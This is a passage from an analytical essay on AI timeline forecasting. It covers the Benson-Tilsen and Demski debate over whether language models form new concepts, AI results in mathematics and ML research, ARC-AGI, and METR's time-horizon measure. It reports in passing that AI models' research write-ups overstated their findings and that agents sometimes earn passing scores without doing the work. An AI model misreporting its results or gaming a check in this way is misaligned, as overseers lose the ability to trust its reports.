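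The average rate is nearly as uncertain as the number. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks on the way to today's models, including multilayer neural networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. A new one came about every five years counting from 2010, but only about every fourteen years counting from 1967. Benson-Tilsen might not accept all of them, since his own examples of significant ideas include universal computation, a far larger idea than a new way of training chatbots.

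The post estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Language models had been around for nine years, so the rule gives an equally important new paradigm a 50% chance of appearing within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. For a change as large as deep learning, the corresponding periods are sixteen years and five years. The post treats these as upper limits on the wait because the number of researchers is growing so fast. They cover only one new paradigm, so a forecaster who thinks AGI needs several in a row would have to allow time for each.

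Benson-Tilsen also wanted to stretch or compress the curve to follow the number of people doing original AI research. If the pace of insight doubled, the chance of finding five within ten years would rise from 5% to 37%, as shown in the right-hand column of the table. He told Demski that AI could speed up the research that leads to AGI, but probably not by much more than a factor of two. On this model, even a factor of two would make the forecast much shorter.

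### Demski's replies

Demski's main reply was that AI companies have already changed their training methods twice, each time raising the limit set by human text. Training on human judgments raised it to the quality people can recognize, which is higher than what they can produce. Training on problems a computer can grade raised it again, to the highest performance people can test, which is far above the human level.

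This addresses the argument directly, and its strongest form concerns a model's own concepts. Benson-Tilsen had said that the process of discovery is missing from the training data, because mathematicians publish their theorems and leave out the false starts and discarded ideas. Demski answered that graded problems make such a record less necessary, because a model tries many lines of reasoning and training reinforces those that work. He expects that as the theorems get harder, the model will have to invent abstractions to prove them. If he is right, training on scorable tasks can produce the ability that Benson-Tilsen says those tasks fail to reveal. Benson-Tilsen's remaining defense is that such training rewards short stretches of thought, while the ideas he has in mind come from years of struggling with a problem.

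Mateusz Bagiński, who took part in the live discussion, raised another objection. He said that Demski suggested a fix for each shortcoming of language models that somebody named, but should expect more that nobody had named yet. Bagiński compared this to whack-a-mole and noted that people worried about AI safety make the same complaint about piecemeal safety fixes. Demski answered that the two cases differ because safety researchers may get only one chance with a superintelligent machine, while capability researchers can fail and try again as often as they like.

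The chance to retry is a good reason to think that builders don't need a complete theory of intelligence before they start, but it is much less useful for predicting dates. Bagiński replied that the shortcomings might share a cause that piecemeal fixes don't reach, and that the claim under discussion was a 60% chance by 2030, not success with unlimited time. Demski thought that researchers who kept fixing individual problems would eventually notice what the problems had in common. Demski may well be right, but forecasting a date would also require an estimate of how long that would take.

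He got around this difficulty by arguing that AI doesn't need to match every human ability, as long as it improves at the ones that speed up AI research. He thinks the field has long had more ideas than it could try out. A professor might have a design in mind that would take several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If AI could build such a design in a few weeks, researchers could test all the neglected ideas, combine the good ones and learn from the results, even if none of the ideas came from AI.

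This bypasses Benson-Tilsen's argument, because Demski could grant that models form no concepts and that people still lack important research ideas. The dispute is then about what slows research down. Benson-Tilsen says that most scientists never have the kind of idea that matters and a lucky one has it once, so more free time would not produce ten times as many. He adds that the companies are mostly not looking for such ideas, and claims that faster coding would not remove this bottleneck. Demski was unsure how far the bypass works. In his closing remarks he conceded that, on some definitions of "creative", models with no creativity would not set off a wave of AI-driven innovation.

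Demski's last reply was about data. Benson-Tilsen had cited the huge amount of text that models need as a sign that they lack something people have. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. By changing the design and training repeatedly on the same text, they got models to roughly the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen asked why anyone should care about such a weak result. Demski said he had once thought even this impossible, because he believed the network design made models inefficient learners. He said the budgets were small, so a serious effort might get as far as GPT-4. He added that larger models generally learn more from the same data.

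The BabyLM result counts against one piece of Benson-Tilsen's evidence. It shows that models waste data at least partly because of what companies have chosen to work on. But the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was Demski's conjecture, and Benson-Tilsen told another commenter, who had relied on it, that this was updating on hypothetical evidence. He also called data efficiency a sideline. A large gain in efficiency would probably shorten his timeline somewhat, while a model that produced interesting concepts of its own would shorten it much more.

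Demski ended the debate less confident than he began, giving about a 30% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2030 after earlier estimates of 50% and 60%. Major changes in training had come about once every two years, so he expected only one or two more before AI itself became a big help to researchers. Either those changes would have to be enough, or scaling would have to succeed before its funding ran out around 2028. He gave scaling alone no more than a 10% chance of producing superintelligence by 2030.

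If AGI needed exactly two more changes of that size, and they kept arriving every two years on average, the chance of getting both between mid-2025 and the start of 2030 would be about 66% by the Erlang formula. His 30% is less than half of that, so he apparently seriously doubted that two such changes would be enough. Benson-Tilsen still thought 30% was too high. He thought such a short timeline required evidence that the companies were close to AGI and that they were working on the missing parts, and he had not heard a convincing case for either.

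## Can a claim about concepts be tested?

Kokotajlo's demand for a way to measure progress on concepts can be developed into an argument that forecasters don't need to consider concepts. Suppose two AI systems differ in their ability to form concepts. If they can do all the same things, the difference can't affect when AI does anything, so a forecaster can ignore it. If they differ on some task, a forecaster can predict when AI will do that task without considering concepts.

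The first half of the dilemma is right, but the second half overlooks timing. Imagine two students who get full marks on last year's exam, one because she understands the subject and the other because he memorized the answers. This year's exam will separate them, but anyone predicting the results today would be helped by knowing how each of them studied. A claim about concepts can help a forecast in the same way, by connecting what people know now about a system's training and failures to tasks that nobody can give it yet. But the claim has to predict something that people can observe before the target date. Otherwise they can't find out whether to trust it.

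### Judgment without a fixed test

Benson-Tilsen thinks it is unreasonable to demand a precise test. People constantly rely on judgments they couldn't define well enough to bet on, such as whether a defendant acted intentionally or whether a project is worth doing. He thinks he should be able to say that you can tell these systems don't understand things, and discuss that claim, without first predicting a specific failure. Any task he named might turn out to be common in the training data, or easy to do without creativity.

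Benson-Tilsen also describes ways to pass a test while missing its point. When a commenter asked whether a useful new mathematical definition from a language model would surprise him, he answered that a short program could print a long list of definitions by combining known properties, and that some would probably be new and useful. A developer could also train a small model on the internal activity of a large one, then announce that the small model had reached the same scores with very little data, even though the large model had needed all the usual data. He expects that if he dismissed such a result, people would accuse him of moving the goalposts.

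The comparison with criminal intent is only partly convincing. Jurors judge people whose minds work much like their own, and lawyers on both sides can challenge the evidence. Benson-Tilsen himself argues that language models mislead us by showing signs that reliably indicate understanding in people. If he is right, the impression that a model doesn't understand may also be misleading.

His examples do show that a fixed test can be a poor substitute for judgment. Forecasters could instead agree in advance on who will judge. In 2030, for example, a panel of mathematicians could list the concepts introduced since 2025 that they find most useful, and the forecasters could count how many came from AI. A program that printed thousands of definitions would do little to raise the count, because the panel would list only the ones that mathematicians had taken up. But mathematicians can take years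 to adopt an idea, so the answer might come too late to help.

### Removing an idea from the training data

In the comments on his 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen suggested an experiment in which a developer would remove everything related to angular momentum from a model's training data but leave in momentum and rotation as separate subjects. Angular momentum is the quantity that explains why a skater spins faster when she pulls in her arms. After training, the developer would give the model some examples and time to think, then ask it questions about angular momentum. Benson-Tilsen wrote that correct answers would be surprising and impressive. He contrasted angular momentum with a category like "red and smaller than a microwave", which a model could pick up from examples without forming any really new idea.

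Nick Tarleton later told Benson-Tilsen that he expected a current or near-future reasoning model to pass. He thought a model that saw several problems involving angular momentum would notice the same quantity in all of them. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would not surprise him much, and that his example had been underspecified and confused.

It was hard to decide what to remove. Many later ideas use angular momentum in their definitions, so they would have to be removed too. The modern formula multiplies an object's position by its momentum using an operation called the cross product. A model that knows this operation already has a large part of the answer, but physicists worked on angular momentum in great detail well before anyone explicitly developed the cross product. Benson-Tilsen wasn't sure whether a model should be able to find the idea without it, or what a failure would imply.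 He concluded that most concepts are like this, large and "smeared out" over intellectual history.

This admission weakens his position somewhat. In 2023 he said a result would be surprising, but it stopped surprising him once it looked feasible, which is just what his critics complain about. His reason also suggests that forming a concept is a matter of degree. If a concept has many parts that people found at different times, a model might find some of them and miss others.

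No one appears to have run the experiment as he described it, but several researchers have proposed or begun something similar. The basic obstacle, as the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha points out, is that every AI model's training data already covers calculus, evolution and relativity. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, try to get around this by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual terminology. This prevents a model from recognizing a name, but the solution is still somewhere in its training data, and the model may recognize the structure of the problem.

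In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes removing the knowledge from a finished model, using techniques designed to make models forget private or dangerous information. The experimenter would pick a theorem and list everything that leads to it, including paraphrases, supporting results and indirect chains of reasoning. The experimenter would then make the model forget the whole list, give it only basic axioms and tools, and ask for a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Yang also suggests removing a well-known algorithm for finding a phrase in a text, then testing whether the model can reinvent it.

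Yang, who has not run the experiment, seems too optimistic in expecting a clear answer whichever way it turns out. A success might only mean that some of the knowledge survived, since researchers have found that a little further training can bring back what a model supposedly forgot. A failure might mean that the experimenter had removed tools any mathematician would need. Yang's checks for leaks and for damage to unrelated skills would help, but the experimenter would still have to decide which ideas belong on the list, a decision Benson-Tilsen was unable to make.

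A cutoff date avoids much of this problem, because text written before an idea existed can't contain the idea's consequences. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a language model trained on English text from before 1931. They want to find out whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computing machine Alan Turing described in 1936. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

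So far Levine and colleagues have reported a much easier test. They showed talkie some short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write others. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests that it had some grasp of reversing an operation, but inventing the computer would be far harder.

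The test also has two practical problems. Some later text got past the filters, so talkie's output can include facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and a few about the Second World War. Talkie is also much weaker than today's leading models, partly because the scanned text of old books contains so many errors. In controlled experiments, training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on text transcribed by people. If talkie failed to invent the helicopter, we could therefore infer little about what a leading model could do with the same information.

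### Three results that would count

When pressed for specific results that would shorten his timeline, Benson-Tilsen named three:

1. An AI comes up, on its own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as those from human mathematicians.
2. An AI does insightful science on its own.
3. An AI performs as well as current language models after training on 300 times less data.

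These are much better than "you can tell" because they describe events that people could recognize. The first two still need judges, who could disagree about "many", "insightful" and "on its own". The third looks like a plain measurement, but "current" needs a date, and he would reject a model that learned from a larger model's internal activity.

### New concepts in mathematics

Some of the best evidence on the first comes from a 1966 problem about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where none divides another. Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed a question about primitive sets whose numbers are all large. The mathematician Jared Lichtman had worked on it for years before OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro produced a proof in 2026, in a run without human help.

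The proof relies on the von Mangoldt function, which number theorists have long used to study primes. It assigns log *p* to any power of a prime *p*, and zero to every other number. Its values over all the divisors of *n* add up to log *n*. For 12, the divisors that contribute are 2, 3 and 4, and log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12. Dividing these values by log *n* gives weights that add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities for random steps between a number and its divisors. A series of random steps, each depending only on the current position, is a Markov chain, another familiar tool.

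Lichtman, Terence Tao and others then developed the method in a paper. They used it to prove the 1966 conjecture and a related one about chains of divisors, to give a short new proof of a theorem that had taken Lichtman four years to prove, and to settle a revised version of a conjecture that many saw as unifying the area. GPT-5.4 Pro and an early version of GPT-5.5 Pro helped with several of these results. For one of them, the main human contributions were a chain that moves downward through a number's divisors and the suggestion of two supporting results. The human authors wrote and reviewed the final proofs, starting from the AI versions where they could.

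Both ingredients were old, but nobody seems to have combined them in the years since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. Lichtman compared the combination to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of taste and convention. He called the proof clever but did not call it original. Tao wrote that it revealed a tighter connection between two areas of mathematics than anyone had made explicit, though he could see hints of that connection in earlier work. He considered this a meaningful contribution well beyond the original problem. The experts therefore saw the proof as a new use of known concepts, and they found it valuable enough to build on.

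The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. It says that another polynomial map can undo such a map if a certain quantity, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero constant everywhere. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown the conjecture to be false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Something must therefore have guided the search, but the counterexample is only a set of formulas, so it doesn't show whether that guidance involved a new idea. Tao took on the separate job of explaining it.

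The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a better candidate for a new idea, because it required a method. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with up to three variables each. It held that any algorithm for this problem needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it, and Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input. Humans had formulated the hypothesis decades earlier, and humans posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). That they simplified it so quickly suggests that specialists could understand the algorithm with concepts they already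 had. This is also true of many good human ideas, so it doesn't settle whether this one was new.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was more of a collaboration. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers had been open since 1859. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided the approach until Claude, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The first version was 17 million lines of Lean, and a version posted five days later had 76,000. A proof checker can confirm that every step follows, but it can't identify which definitions are worth keeping. Mathematicians will decide that by using some of them in other work, and two weeks is too little time to know which.

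None of these results clearly meets the first condition. The primitive-sets method comes closest, but it is a single method and Benson-Tilsen asked for many concepts. A commenter on his 2023 essay had suggested an easier test. The commenter took the essay to imply that language models would not produce any new, useful concept that was widely adopted in an existing field within three years. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, except for weak cases in which a model "kinda helped". If the three years began with the essay, they ended in July 2026. The primitive-sets method appeared just before then. Whether it counts depends on how widely number theorists adopt it and whether a new combination of old tools is a concept.

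Even so, the results should count against Benson-Tilsen's view to some extent. In 2023 he wrote that he would be quite impressed if a language model could tell valid proofs from invalid ones in reasonable generality. Models now find proofs that had eluded mathematicians for more than a century. Someone who thinks models form almost no concepts should have considered this less likely than someone who thinks the ability is growing, so the results favor the second view, even if no single proof is decisive. Benson-Tilsen could reply that proving hard theorems requires fewer new concepts than people had assumed, as he argued about conversation. He may be correct again, but each time he makes this argument, fewer observations remain that could show him to be wrong.

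### Insightful science without help

AI has done much worse when asked to invent a machine learning method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Epoch AI picked a training technique from a recent paper that the models had not seen, then asked AI agents to discover one that was equally good. The agents could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Epoch AI then measured their improvement as a percentage of the improvement from the human technique. For example, if the human technique raised a score by 20 points, one that raised it by 3 would count as 15%.

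The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the technique's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully matching the human method, but it was already in their training data, so their results are weak evidence of invention. Such a test quickly becomes outdated, because evaluators need a new technique once the old one appears in training data.

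The low scores fit Benson-Tilsen's view, but they don't show that the models lack concepts. As its name suggests, the human technique combines known ideas. It was also an already published success, and most human researchers trying to improve a training method would probably not match it on their first attempt. The result covers only one technique, and an agent could fail because it ran poor experiments or gave up on a good idea.

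*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, provides direct evidence of that last problem. Researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both of the agents' reports.

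AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the same team, reports that the expert reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive. But the agents quickly dropped those directions because of tests on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When their own AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, they added caveats instead of changing course. The main obstacle seems to have been a lack of judgment and persistence, which a forecaster who asked only about new concepts would miss. Two papers are a small sample, though, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the reports and may have preferred their own approaches.

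In a separate experiment, the company Prime Intellect gave Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other models a research task with quick feedback, and cut off their internet access so they couldn't use other people's solutions. None of them produced a fundamentally new method, and the components that worked all resembled published ones. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted noisy results. Models can therefore become much better at research, at least for a while, without becoming visibly more original.

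According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI specialists said that most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from people. Those who worked on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas, but those who worked on the first stage had developed some solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the agent at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident that this would last. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise describes people as central to the company's research, even though agents now complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

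The second condition is therefore unmet in machine learning, and whether it is met in mathematics depends on whether a proof counts as insightful science. One explanation is that a proof either works or doesn't, whereas a machine learning experiment can fail for many reasons unrelated to the idea behind it. This fits Benson-Tilsen's claim that AI is strongest where success is easy to score. However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the mathematical results came from unreleased models, which may be stronger than the ones Epoch AI tested.

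### Current performance from less data

The third condition is the furthest from being met. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. One three-hundredth of that is 50 billion. No developer appears to have announced a model that matches those of 2024, let alone 2026, after training on so little text and without learning from a larger model.

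For comparison, Levine and colleagues trained talkie on 260 billion tokens, about five times that amount, and it is weaker than GPT-3 was in 2020. They estimate they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think should be enough to match the original ChatGPT. Their text is of unusually poor quality and they were not trying to use less data, so the comparison is a rough guide to the difficulty, not a limit.

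Developers also have little reason to make models learn from less data. They can buy more computing power and collect or generate more text, and customers pay for what a model can do, regardless of how much data it needed. If AI reaches the target by using enormous amounts of data before it learns efficiently, the third condition will have failed as an early warning. For Benson-Tilsen, poor efficiency matters mainly as a sign that models lack the algorithms that would produce both efficient learning and new insights. That is a bridge assumption, and the mathematical results are some evidence against it, because they suggest that a system can learn inefficiently and still find useful new methods.

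### Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet has made the most sustained attempt to turn a claim of this kind into a benchmark. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone doesn't count for much, because a developer can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or practice. His formula scores a system higher for tasks that differ from what it has met before, and lower the more knowledge and experience it needed. A chess program that has played millions of games may be very skilled, but a child who plays decently after an afternoon has shown more intelligence by this definition.

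Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI, originally consisted of puzzles made of colored grids. The test taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object, and each one uses a different rule. Language models did badly for years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% within the contest's cost limit and 88% with far more computing. Chollet accepted this as a real advance in adapting to new tasks, and his organization has since released harder versions.

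The newest version uses small interactive games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. The score compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number people need. This version is closer to Chollet's definition because it measures how quickly a system learns during the test.

The results depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the game. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. With software that kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as much text. Much of what looked like slow learning was therefore the result of deleting the model's earlier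 work. A forecaster who compared an old score from the official software with a new score from the other software would mistake the effect of the software for progress in the model.

Even the higher score is well short of human efficiency, so the benchmark still shows a weakness that the mathematical results don't. But a player works out the rules of a game in minutes, whereas Benson-Tilsen is concerned with ideas that take years to develop. He could reasonably group ARC-AGI with other short, easily scored tasks, so a perfect score wouldn't refute his main claim. Low scores are still hard to reconcile with the view that models already learn the way people do.

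After o3's result, Chollet suggested a criterion that doesn't depend on any single version of his benchmark. He wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can make new tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Developers can't prepare for tasks that don't exist yet, which answers part of Benson-Tilsen's complaint about fixed tests. His critics can also observe how long each new version lasts and how hard its designers had to work to find tasks that AI couldn't do.

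## How does a forecast from performable tasks work?

A list of the tasks AI can do today doesn't show how fast AI is improving. To measure that, a forecaster has to put very different tasks on one scale. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, does this by timing how long tasks take skilled people. A four-hour task ranks above a ten-minute one, whatever the two tasks involve.

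METR uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model should complete with a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a post critical of the measure, the time horizon became the main input to the timeline forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write.

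Measuring tasks by how long they take a person avoids a problem with ordinary benchmarks, whose scores don't form a single trend when one test replaces another. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but scores then stopped rising near 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Researchers replaced MMLU with a harder exam, but nobody can say how much harder it is. With human time as the measure, GPT-2, which could do tasks that take a person two seconds, can go on the same chart as models that can do half a day's work.

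### From tasks to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure with six steps:

1. Choose tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score.
2. Pay skilled people to do them, and record how long they take.
3. Have an AI agent attempt each task six times.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
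5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
6. Plot that length against the model's release date, and repeat for other models.

Since January 2026, METR has used 228 tasks. Sixty-six of them, such as completing a single word of code, take a person a few seconds. Another 157 come from a collection named HCAST and include looking up a fact and setting up a web server. The last five come from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning. The longest tasks take a person about 30 hours.

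The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average. If several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so times of two hours and eight hours give a task length of four hours. They are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract, so somebody who already knew the project would often be faster.

A long task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand separate math problems that take an hour each don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one and finish in an hour. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

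A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's reviewers check suspicious successes by hand because agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the work.

### The success curve

The curve is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

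P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and α sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logarithms is zero and σ(0) is 0.5.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a two-hour horizon and α is 0.7 for each doubling of task length. A half-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(1.4), or about 80%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is σ(−1.4), or about 20%.

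| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 11% |

METR fits *h* and α separately for each model by choosing the values that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely. It gives closely related tasks less weight, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

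A 50% chance of success at two hours could mean that the model succeeds half the time on every two-hour task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest. Actual results fall between these extremes. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that wants to use such a model would therefore learn more from which tasks it can do than from its average success rate.

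### How fast the horizon has grown

Lee gives rounded horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months. That is about seven and a half doublings, or one every four to five months.

METR's trend lines use more models. In the original paper, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1 after adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The estimate of the long-run growth rate barely changed, but the estimate for growth since 2023 became noticeably faster.

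| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The difference between the columns comes mostly from the new tasks. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early values and raising the later ones makes the line steeper, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and considers the new set better overall.

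The difference between the rows is harder to interpret. Growth may really have sped up, but 2024 and 2025 are a short period to fit a line to. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. Its author attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, here meaning training on problems with gradable answers. Companies could increase spending on this training very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, so the author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once it is a sizable part. This kind of argument is useful to a task-based forecaster because it gives a reason to prefer one rate over another, instead of just choosing a starting year.

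METR argues that an exponential fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It also rejects an S-curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but there may still be one.

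### From 12 hours to a month

A forecaster extends the trend by picking a horizon, counting the doublings needed to reach it, and multiplying by the doubling time. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, and a working month is about 167 hours. A month-long horizon is therefore 13.9 times longer, or 3.8 doublings away (log₂ 13.9 = 3.8). Counting from February 2026, that takes about 27 months at seven months per doubling, which gives spring 2028, or about 16 months at 131 days per doubling, which gives June 2027.

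The starting point is just as uncertain as the rate. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66 hours.

| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35 months | 27 months | 9 months |
| 131 days | 22 months | 16 months | 6 months |
| 89 days | 15 months | 11 months | 4 months |

A forecaster should fit a line to all the models instead of starting from the latest one, because this reduces the effect of a single bad estimate. Even so, the table shows why quoting one date from the chart is a mistake. The dates are also only for when models reach a given horizon. To forecast when AI research will be automated, the forecaster has to decide what horizon that would require and whether success on test tasks carries over to real work.

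Such a forecast can go wrong quickly. When Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month or so later, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made at that time already felt much too conservative. In May 2026, with over seven months of the year left, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

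### Why a 50% success rate?

A 50% horizon can easily give the wrong impression, since few employers would keep an assistant who failed at half of the work. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which for Opus 4.6 was only about an hour and ten minutes, compared with 12 hours at 50%. The model's curve was therefore flatter than the one in the example above, with an α of about 0.4 per doubling.

If a forecaster requires 80% success on month-long tasks, Opus 4.6 is 7.2 doublings away instead of 3.8. If the 80% horizon also doubles every 131 days, the extra doublings add more than 14 months to the forecast. The choice of success rate can matter about as much as the choice between the old and new growth rates.

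METR says it doesn't report a 99% horizon because it couldn't measure one reliably. In the example with a two-hour horizon, the curve reaches 99% at a task length of about 76 seconds. METR would need a great many tasks of that length to tell 99% from 97%, and people's times on very short tasks are hard to measure accurately. Also, if mistakes in the instructions made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model couldn't reach 99%.

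METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it at 99%. Even if all the horizons grow at the same rate, AI may need many more doublings of the horizon to do a job that allows one failure in a hundred than a job that allows one in two.

### What limits the measurement

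**Few people have done the longest tasks.** METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. Researchers estimated the length of the other 26, sometimes with help from an expert. In March 2026, METR found that about 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four.

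Errors of this size inflate the horizon of a model that succeeds on the tasks with the longest recorded times. Those tasks are more likely than others to be ones whose length METR overestimated, just as the top scorers on an exam are more likely to have been lucky. One rough correction would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven and a half, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

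Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people. The effect on a forecast depends on the kind of bias. If the people METR hires took twice as long as they should on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be right. The forecast for a month-long horizon would be too early by one doubling time. A bias that grows with the length of the task would be worse, because it would make progress look faster than it is. METR has so few measured times for long tasks that it can't easily tell which kind of bias it has.

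**Horizon estimates depend on the shape of the fitted curve.** A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. These failures flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

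Until March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which flattened the curves further. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35%. In METR's comparison, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, which suggests that METR doesn't have enough data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

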